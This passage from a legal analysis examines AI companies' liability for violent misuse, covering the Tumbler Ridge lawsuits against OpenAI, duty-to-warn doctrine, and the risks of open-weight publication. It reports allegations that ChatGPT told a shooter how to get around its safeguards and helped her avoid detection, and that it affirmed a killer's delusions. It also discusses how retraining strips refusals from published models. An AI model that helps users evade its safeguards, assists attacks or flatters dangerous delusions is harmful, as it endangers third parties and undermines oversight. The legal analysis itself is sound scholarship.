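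In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. The same requirement later defeated Mexico's suit against the gun makers. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not claim that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that Masharipov had ever used them. The justices worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. They also found that a communications company had no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using its service illegally.

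Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff needs strong evidence of a guilty mind if the defendant's help was slight, but if the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the defendant meant to take part. A chatbot that gives one person step-by-step help with an attack assists more directly than a platform that carries everybody's posts, though the plaintiff would still have to show what somebody at the company knew.

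Sotomayor wrote that knowledge can sometimes prove intent. A man who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, may be liable for aiding the shooting even if he hoped it wouldn't happen. Proving intent this way requires specific knowledge, which the gun makers in Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson had lacked. In her view, Cox lacked it too, because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

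Her test is still harder to meet than negligent entrustment. Janet Delana's warning made it likely that her daughter would misuse a gun, which was enough for Missouri's Supreme Court, but nobody could have been certain of it.

### Should a rule for copying govern injuries?

*Cox* directly affects AI companies when their users infringe copyright. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, lists generative AI services among the businesses it may matter to. But *Cox* does not decide claims over shootings or hacking. The Court was interpreting a federal statute, while state courts decide most injury claims under their own law. Thomas's reluctance to add to what Congress wrote gives a state judge no reason to narrow negligence, which judges created. *Taamneh* is more likely to influence state courts, because the justices drew its definition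 of aiding from older tort cases.

Even if a state court adopts *Taamneh* in full, that settles only whether the provider aided the killer. The plaintiff can still argue that the provider was itself careless. The plaintiff suing New Jersey's taverns did not have to prove that they intended Robert Nichols to crash. *Taamneh*'s remark about the lack of a duty to cut off customers will help providers in negligence cases, but the family in that case had identified no such duty, and state courts can decide for themselves whether one exists.

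The size of statutory damages is another reason to confine *Cox* to copying. Suppose a family would lose $1,000 of value if Cox cut off their internet connection, but their teenager would copy ten more songs if it didn't, costing the songs' owners $10. Cutting off the family would do far more harm than good. But at the rate the jury used, those ten songs would expose Cox to nearly $1 million in damages, so a rule that based liability on knowledge would push it to disconnect households, hospitals and universities because of an accusation. Damages for a death are usually closer to the real loss, so the threat of paying them pushes a provider to act mainly in cases like the gun shop's, where refusing one dangerous customer prevents far more harm than it causes.

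The severity of the harm does not settle the question by itself. In *Taamneh*, 39 people had died, and the Court still required culpable participation. The concern for lawful users in *Sony* also applies to a general-purpose model, whose best uses may be as hard to foresee as the market for rented films. An intent test protects those uses better than a negligence test does, but it also protects a provider that ignores an easy precaution. Sotomayor complained that under the majority's rule, internet providers could serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger".

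For some misuse of AI, though, the copyright cases may be the best guide. A swindler who uses a model to write a million fraudulent messages may take $50 from each of several thousand people. None of them is likely to sue over that amount, and because they lost only money, negligence law may not help those who do. An inducement test could still hold a company liable for advertising its model to swindlers, and a tailored-service test could hold one liable for selling a model useful only for fraud.

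## What a hosted service knows: the lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed

OpenAI knew much more about one of its users than Cox learned from the notices it received, which identified an internet connection and a song. OpenAI staff had reviewed what the user wrote to ChatGPT about gun violence and closed her account eight months before she killed eight people. The lawsuits that followed will test whether a provider that knows this much about a user must do more than close her account.

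### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account. They debated telling the police and decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. OpenAI later said the conversations had not met its threshold for a police report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

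Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting, Bond (2026) reported for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself dead. About two dozen other people were injured.

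OpenAI admits that it flagged and closed the first account and did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for this in a letter to the town.

The two sides disagree about how the company made its decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but lack direct evidence.

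Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quoted does not address whether the investigators recommended a report. That question matters more in court than who overruled them, because a recommendation would show that people at the company had recognized the danger.

### The claims and OpenAI's answers

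In April 2026, the families of seven people the shooter had killed or injured, including Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with catastrophic injuries, sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter.

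British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on September 21 (AFP, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026). That suit too alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The attorney general complained that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

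OpenAI has made four main arguments in reply.

1. **The cases belong in Canada.** In September, OpenAI invoked *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. It argued that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.
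2. **It had no duty to warn.** OpenAI says it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens someone who is easy to identify.
3. **The conversations are protected speech.** It argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.
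4. **ChatGPT often refused.** OpenAI counts over 1,800 refusals in Van Rootselaar's conversations and over 500 replies that urged her to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

The first argument suggests a factual defense, since police, doctors and schools may also have had chances to prevent the shooting. Moving the litigation to Canada could also reduce the damages. Canada's Supreme Court capped awards for pain and suffering in 1978, and the inflation-adjusted cap is now somewhat under half a million Canadian dollars.

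McIntyre reported on November 19 that OpenAI had asked for dismissal, while Bot Mutiny dated the motion to December 7, so there may have been more than one filing. No court had ruled on OpenAI's liability by then. In the main ruling so far, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chat logs in full and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

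The plaintiffs' filings, made public on December 8, quote chat logs in which ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar avoid detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) also describes advice the chatbot gave on the day of the attack. The parties are still negotiating over the complete logs, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the quotations are representative.

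### Florida State University and Suzanne Adams

In April 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University. The widow of one of them is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow says cannot shield its conduct.

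Florida's attorney general is running a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the same shooting. The state has also sued the company for marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn users of its dangers. The lawsuit makes an ordinary product claim about what OpenAI should have told customers, unlike the claim that it should have called the police.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT reassured Soelberg that he was sane and confirmed his delusions that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. He did not discuss a plan to kill her in the conversations he had posted online.

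### What the company must have known

These suits allege that OpenAI failed to warn anyone, that ChatGPT failed to refuse, and that ChatGPT encouraged the killer. Each allegation requires proof of a different kind of knowledge.

To win a claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, plaintiffs have to show that the company knew, or had enough information to realize, that a particular user might attack somebody. The June 2025 review gives the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs evidence much like Janet Delana's telephone call to the gun shop. Their case is weaker on Van Rootselaar's second account, because OpenAI says nobody there knew she had returned. They would have to show that a careful company would have recognized her. In the Florida case, OpenAI denies that it had any such knowledge, so the widow needs evidence that the company flagged the gunman or should have done so.

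A claim that ChatGPT should have refused is a design claim, so it does not require anyone at OpenAI to have known of the user. The plaintiffs have to show that the company should have expected some people to ask for help with a shooting, and that a reasonable safeguard would have withheld it. ChatGPT's alleged replies are relevant to this claim. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarized reports in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards and had advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made.

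The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI show that it had safeguards, but not that they were adequate. Because so many refusals would give the company a good deal of information about a user, the plaintiffs could argue that a reasonable design would send a person's conversations to a human reviewer after far fewer. The strength of this argument depends on how many refusals came from the second account, which the company says it did not know existed.

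OpenAI also says that after its models became more cautious in fall 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the change and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If she got important help elsewhere, the plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT's answers caused the deaths.

A claim that ChatGPT encouraged a killer can rest on negligence or on aiding and abetting. For negligence, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI should have known its model tended to agree with violent or deluded users. The Adams suit is mainly a negligence case, since the estate does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the murder. OpenAI had some notice of the tendency, because in April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable.

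Aiding and abetting is much harder to prove. Under *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court's decision on the Istanbul nightclub massacre, a company must have consciously taken part in the wrong. ChatGPT's replies may have directly helped the attacker, but they are not evidence that an employee knew of the attack and wanted it to succeed. The model is not a person whose knowledge the law can attribute to OpenAI. Unless the plaintiffs find evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about the plan and chose to keep helping, negligence is their better claim.

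### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

The therapist's duty that OpenAI disclaims comes from a California decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad. The therapist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her about two months later, after she came home.

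Her parents sued the university, its therapists and the police. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist has a *special relationship* with a patient, as a jailer does with a prisoner, which makes it an exception to the usual no-duty rule. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

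The court dismissed the claim against the police, who also knew of the threat, because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. *Tarasoff* therefore did not hold that anyone who learns of a danger must warn others, and this is the main obstacle to extending it to an AI company.

Most states now have some version of the rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counted 29 that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that have recognized neither rule. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that courts could extend the duty to AI companies for several reasons:

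- The duty rests on special knowledge of a danger posed by someone for whom one bears a particular responsibility. A company that has flagged and reviewed a user's conversations may fit that description.
- A therapist who issues a warning breaks a strict duty of confidentiality. A chatbot company has a weaker one, so it gives up less by making a report.
- The claim is ordinary negligence about what people at the company did, so a court can largely avoid the questions of whether a model is a product and why it gave a certain answer.

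The argument from confidentiality has a drawback, since confidentiality is weaker partly because the relationship is weaker. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can sometimes have him confined, while a content reviewer may see only a few flagged messages from a stranger. Lior acknowledges that even therapists predict violence poorly and that reviewers have less expertise.

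Another difficulty is that many violent users name no victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn anybody when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. He killed one within a day of his release. OpenAI's motion relies on the same distinction between named and unnamed victims. Reporting a threat to the police avoids part of this problem, because they can visit the person who made it without knowing whom he means to attack. But a court following *Thompson* might still find no duty to report.

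*Tarasoff* also did not require the violence to be imminent. OpenAI's threshold of immediate risk might have excluded Poddar, whose intended victim was on another continent, and it did exclude a user who attacked eight months later. Requiring imminence spares many harmless people a police visit but misses attackers who plan slowly.

The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* for all their claims. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the no-duty rule protects people who did nothing to create the risk, so if ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar prepare, OpenAI could owe the ordinary duty of reasonable care. The failure to warn would then be one of several alleged examples of carelessness. *Tarasoff* matters most if the plaintiffs cannot show that the chatbot's help made the attack more likely.

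Even a plaintiff who establishes a duty has to prove that a warning would have worked, which in most courts means showing that the police would more likely than not have prevented the killings. That could be difficult after eight months, because the police would have had to find enough evidence in an old conversation to keep Van Rootselaar away from guns until February.

### False alarms

Attackers are so rare among a large provider's users that even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people.

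Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 50 of them will carry out a deadly attack this year after discussing it with the chatbot. The company's software flags 45 of the 50 and one in a thousand of the other users, which produces about 500,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged user in 11,000 is an attacker, so the company should not report everyone its software flags.

Suppose that human reviewers read the flagged conversations, clear 99 percent of the harmless users and correctly identify 36 of the 45 attackers. The company then reports 5,036 people, of whom about one in 140 is dangerous. If the police stop two-thirds of the reported attackers, they prevent 24 attacks. At $5 million of harm per attack, as in the gun shop example, the reports prevent $120 million of harm. If each report costs $10,000 in police time and harm to the person reported, the total cost is about $50 million,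 so reporting is worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If they clear only 90 percent of the harmless users, the company reports about 50,000 people at a cost of $500 million, far more than the attacks would have cost. The harm could also exceed $10,000 per innocent person, because sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can end in a death.

These figures are invented. AI companies do not seem to have published how many users they report to the police for threatening violence, or how many of those reports were justified. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Janet Delana's daughter was known to be suicidal before she killed her father, but a company that reported every suicidal user as a possible murderer would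 overwhelm the police.

False alarms are therefore a good argument against requiring a report for every flag, but a weaker one for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case. Its software had flagged the account and its staff had reviewed it, so the company only had to decide whether to report one user whom, according to the plaintiffs, trained investigators considered a credible threat. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward for this reason, and recommends starting with a narrow duty that covers conversations a company's systems have flagged.

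Liability is harder to decide when the software raises alarms and nobody acts on them. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Courts have not settled whether a company knows something that only its software has detected. If such detection doesn't count as knowledge, the company has a reason to leave the alarms unread. If it does count, a plaintiff's lawyer can later use any of the 500,000 false alarms in the example against the company.

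### Privacy and the reward for not looking

People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles, and monitoring for violence means that software, and sometimes strangers, will read what they write. Some lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing too little with what it read in users' chats. Two ChatGPT users have also filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

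Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance that governments would then exploit, and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The amendment does not normally restrict private companies, but it can apply when the government makes a company search on its behalf. A duty to report what the company has already found raises fewer of these problems than a duty to search.

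But if a company's duty covers only what it has found, it has a financial reason to find less. In the example, monitoring identified 45 attackers, and the reviewers wrongly cleared nine of them. Suppose juries find all nine mistakes careless and award $5 million for each, so the company owes $45 million. If it had never monitored its users, it would have owed nothing, and the 24 attacks that the police prevented would have gone ahead.

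Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness because there is evidence that serious harm is already occurring. That may be too optimistic, since the doctrine may not apply to a company that knows only that some of its 500 million users must be dangerous. The "should know" standard that New Jersey applied to taverns addresses this problem more directly. Under it, a company that did not monitor its users could be liable for $120 million for the 24 attacks that reasonable monitoring would have prevented, which would give it a strong reason to monitor them. But a court would then be requiring the surveillance that worries Lior.

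Congress has chosen the narrower duty for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires a company that learns of such material on its service to report it to a national clearinghouse, but does not require the company to search for it. Many companies search anyway, and OpenAI made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Voluntary searching works fairly well for this material because software can match a picture against a list of known illegal ones, but no such list exists for conversations that precede a murder.

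*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5 percent. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, or patients may have stopped confiding in them. The study has the same weakness as the comparisons of dram shop laws, since states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. But the same effect could occur with chatbots, because a user who expects ChatGPT to report him can say less, switch to another company's service, or run a published model on his own computer.

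## What a developer still controls after publishing the weights

When someone misuses a published model on his own computer, the developer has no account to close or logs to read, and it cannot refuse his requests. If somebody warns the developer about him, as Janet Delana warned the gun shop, the developer can call the police but cannot take the model back.

The developer also loses most of its ability to repair the model. If a closed provider discovers that its model encourages some depressed users to kill themselves, it can change the model for everybody at once. A developer that has published the weights can post a corrected version, but Ramakrishnan points out that it cannot monitor or correct the copies people already have.

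A developer may not know everything its published model can do, because a little extra training often makes a model much better at a task, and people may find the best methods only after release. Ramakrishnan concludes that publishing a model irreversibly gives the world all its abilities, including any that malicious retraining might bring out.

### Decisions before publication

The developer's control therefore lies almost entirely in decisions it makes before it publishes:

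1. It chooses the training data. A user can usually undo a model's training to refuse requests more easily than he can teach it a subject it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues left material on biological threats out of the data for a fairly small model, which then largely resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in. The model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied himself.
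2. It decides which dangerous abilities to test for, such as help with pathogens or with attacks on computers.
3. It decides whether to test the model with its safeguards removed. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it and tested that copy.
4. It decides whether to release the model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its text generator GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones. A developer can also host a model for some months and see how people misuse it before publishing the weights.
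5. It writes the license and the documentation. At a panel discussion that the law firm Morrison Foerster summarized in MoFo's *SXSW Retrospective*, one speaker described attaching custom licenses and acceptable-use policies to models that people might misuse.

A jury could find any of these decisions careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), the model bill that would treat the most advanced AI models as products, would have courts consider whether a developer that had published the weights, or might do so, tested for the removal of safeguards. It would also require developers to keep their test results for six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt its case.

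A developer's license may affect who pays for a murder committed with the model's help, though it will not prevent the murder. Under the U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, a use that the developer intended does not count as misuse or as a substantial modification. If the developer names no intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and how it distributed the model. A developer that invites everyone to adapt its model for any purpose could therefore find it hard to blame someone else's adaptation for harm.

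### Arguments for heavier and lighter liability

The case for heavier liability is that developers lack control over weights after publishing them. The threat of a lawsuit gives a closed provider a reason to keep correcting its mistakes as long as people use the model. With published weights, the threat can affect little beyond what the developer does before publication, so a developer that expects no liability at that point has no financial reason to consider harm to strangers. Arnold supported strict liability for open weights partly because companies cannot regain control of them, and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill also makes publishers strictly liable.

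In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) rejects the common assumption that releasing a model for free brings immunity. He traces that assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected hospitals and other charities from suits by people they had carelessly injured. Most American courts have abandoned that doctrine. A free clinic, for example, still has to sterilize its needles, however much good it does. Choi's argument supports a duty of reasonable care for publishers, not strict liability.

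People who favor lighter liability point to several benefits of open release:

- Outside researchers can examine how a model works internally, which helps them study its safety.
- Smaller companies can build on a published model cheaply. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect startups and researchers to do most of their work with such tools. They wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups of this kind.
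- People can keep their conversations private. A doctor who runs a model on her own computer sends no patient's secrets to a company, and there are no chats for a contractor to read. This largely avoids the surveillance that worries Lior, but it protects a misuser's privacy just as well.
- Some authors earn nothing. A volunteer who posts a model for others to use has no income from it to pay damages with, and may stop posting.

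The argument about unpaid authors is much weaker for the most capable models, because volunteers cannot afford to train them. Ramakrishnan observes that a company may publish weights to "commoditize the complement", which means giving away one product so that people will buy another. A company that rents out computers, for example, gains when good models are free. The European Union's exemption for noncommercial open-source software roughly separates volunteers from such companies.

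The other benefits of publishing the model go mostly to people who pay the developer nothing, which counts against strict liability. A court applying negligence would weigh these benefits when deciding whether publishing was reasonable, so they do not justify immunity.

### Punishing theft but not publication

Arnold noted that "what has been published openly can't be stolen," so a rule about stolen weights can have the opposite of its intended effect if it doesn't also cover publication.

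Suppose a company earns $30 million a year more by keeping a model's weights secret than by publishing them. A new law makes the company strictly liable for the misuse of stolen weights but not of published ones. The company spends $20 million a year on security and still faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a theft that leads to $2 billion of harm, which adds $20 million a year in expected liability. Secrecy now costs $40 million a year and earns $30 million, so publishing is more profitable. If publishing raises the yearly chance of the $2 billion harm to 5 percent, the expected harm rises from $20 million to $100 million a year, and the company pays for none of it.

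Theft is a realistic risk. Arnold cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked a week after Meta announced it. Making publishers liable as well would remove the incentive to publish, but would also discourage releases that do far more good than harm. Arnold suggested exempting smaller developers and having Congress pay for secure platforms where outsiders could work with powerful models.

Ordinary negligence law already avoids part of the problem, because it can apply to both theft and publication of weights. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory has a duty to guard against the theft and criminal use of its anthrax. A laboratory that gave anthrax to anyone who asked is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

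California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, requires large developers to describe how they secure weights they have not released. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require similar protection for "nonpublic model weights". Publishing the weights would end that duty but not all of a developer's obligations, because the bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill is pending in a House committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

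### Would another free model have done as well?

A careless publisher's best defense may be that the misuser would have done the same harm without its model. This could be true if an equally capable model was already free to download, or if a search engine would have given the same answers.

The strength of this defense depends partly on which other models were available on the day of the attack. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October, the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

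Other measurements are similar, though the result depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have not seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

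A few months matter little to someone who wants ordinary advice about guns, because much older models or a library could provide it. They matter more in hacking, where an attacker may need to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This worked for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, so an attacker who could have done the same with GLM 5.3 did not need a better model.

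Researchers can measure what a model adds by comparing people who use it with people who have only the internet. OpenAI did this in early 2024 with fifty biology experts and fifty students, on tasks related to making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by less than one point on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. In Anthropic's small 2025 trial, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. These trials tested plans and answers rather than finished weapons, but a developer's defense that a search engine would have helped as much was stronger in 2024 than in 2025.

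Both companies tested their own closed models, and open models have since matched closed models from that time on many tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the potentially dangerous ones. Someone who wants to misuse such a model may therefore not have to remove safeguards.

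Free models also help closed providers in court. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have overtaken the debate over restricting Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. If so, a closed provider that failed to stop a hacker could say that the hacker would have downloaded a free model instead. But people don't always find a substitute after a refusal. The pawn shop that sold Colby Weathers a gun might have argued that another shop would have sold her one, but a jury could still have found that a refusal would have prevented the killing, which happened within an hour of the sale.

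The defense that a misuser would have used another model anyway has a more serious problem if every developer can use it. Suppose five developers publish equally capable models in the same month, and a misuser picks one. Each developer can say that the misuser would otherwise have used one of the other four. If courts accept this, the victim recovers nothing, although the attack could not have happened if all five had kept their weights private. Courts do make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. But both fires reached the house, while the misuser used only one model, so a court might not extend the exception to this case.

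Timing also makes it hard to decide how much a developer should pay. Suppose a free model creates a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion attack, or $100 million of expected harm a year. If a rival would have published an equal model six months later anyway, the first developer's release adds about $50 million of expected harm in total. Charging that developer $100 million for every year that people use the model would exaggerate the effect of its decision, but if each developer paid only for the months before a rival caught up, most of the harm would go uncompensated.

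The *FRONTIER Act*'s definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore point to a textbook or website as an alternative source, but not to a rival's model. The bill governs safety regulation, not lawsuits, but if a court drew the same distinction, developers could not use the availability of a rival's model as a defense.

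Courts can also shift the burden of proof when a victim cannot prove what the misuser would have done without the model. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no warning sign. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A victim could similarly argue that careless publication of the weights meant there were no logs to show how much the model helped the misuser.

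*Haft* would not solve every problem of proof. If users can easily remove a model's safeguards, a plaintiff will struggle to show that stronger ones would have stopped a determined attacker. A stronger argument would be that the developer should not have published the model, or should have left dangerous material out of its training data. That gives some support to Ball's fear that suits over open weights will become challenges to open release itself.

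### When somebody else has altered the model

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with weapons. A stranger retrains it and posts a copy that no longer refuses, and someone else uses that copy in an attack. Arnold warned in 2023 that courts might treat such alterations as intervening causes that end the developer's liability. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the retraining should not end liability if the risk of such retraining was one of the reasons publication was careless. Developers know that people remove safeguards, so they would have trouble arguing that the retraining was unforeseeable.

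The answer changes if the stranger adds an ability that the original model lacked, for example by training it on his own laboratory's unpublished research, because the danger then comes mainly from his work. In many cases, though, his retraining may strengthen an ability the model already had. Publication then helps the victim, because her experts can download the original model and compare it with the altered copy without asking a court for access. If the original performs almost as well with its safeguards removed, the alteration contributed little.

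Courts have disagreed about when a manufacturer is liable after a customer removes a safety device. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a defective design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. Other states allow design claims in such cases. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the New York court held that a maker may still have to warn people about the dangers of foreseeable alterations. Warnings can protect a worker who wants to avoid injury, but not the victim of a misuser who removed the safeguards on purpose.

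The AI LEAD Act's exception for harm caused solely by a modification is narrower than the protection in *Robinson*, because a developer could lose the exception if the original model's abilities contributed to the harm.

The Future of Life Institute's product bill would protect the developer even less. It treats an alteration as substantial only if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on the model's abilities, behavior or risks. It excludes changes that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable, which presumably include the removal of safeguards. The developer would also have to prove that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm.

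The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that occurs within five years of release, whether the harm comes from the published model or from one that others derive from it. This is simpler than product law because a court would not have to decide how substantial an alteration was. The developer would also know when its exposure ended.

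But five years is a long time when better free models may overtake the developer's within months. The developer could owe damages for an attack in the fourth year, although the victims would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. They might get nothing for an attack in the sixth year, even if the model clearly caused it.

Because the bill makes only developers of very large models liable, it would also exempt a small company that retrained a published model and added the dangerous ability. The original developer would pay instead and could seek a contribution only from other large developers. Victims could still sue the small company for negligence, but it might not have much money.

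The bill's general rule makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm, whether or not it was foreseeable and however long after release it occurs. If a court read the five-year clause on published weights as replacing that rule, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a model instead of hosting it. That would recreate the perverse incentive that Arnold identified. The drafters could avoid this by stating that the general rule still applies to published models.

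California's law, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it adds the computing used to modify a model to the computing used to train the original. Read literally, the law treats a company that slightly retrains a very large published model as having a frontier model of its own, so the company may have to meet the law's safety reporting rules. The law regulates developers and does not compensate victims, but a plaintiff could use a modifier's reports as evidence. American courts do not seem to have decided yet whether a developer was careless to publish a model's weights.

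### Companies that host other firms' models

Many people use published models through a host, which has the accounts and logs that the developer gave up. The host can also check requests and answers with separate software, which users cannot remove because they never receive the weights. A host that reviewed a user's messages and recognized a threat would know as much as OpenAI allegedly knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

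But a host did not choose the training data and may not know what the developer's tests found. The Future of Life Institute's product bill partly addresses this by having courts consider whether developers documented a model's known limitations in a form hosts could use. The bill would make a host jointly and severally liable for a defective model if the host's own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The catastrophe bill exempts hosts unless they helped develop the model or belong to the same corporate group as a company that did. It preserves negligence claims against them, so a host that ignored a dangerous customer could still have to pay.

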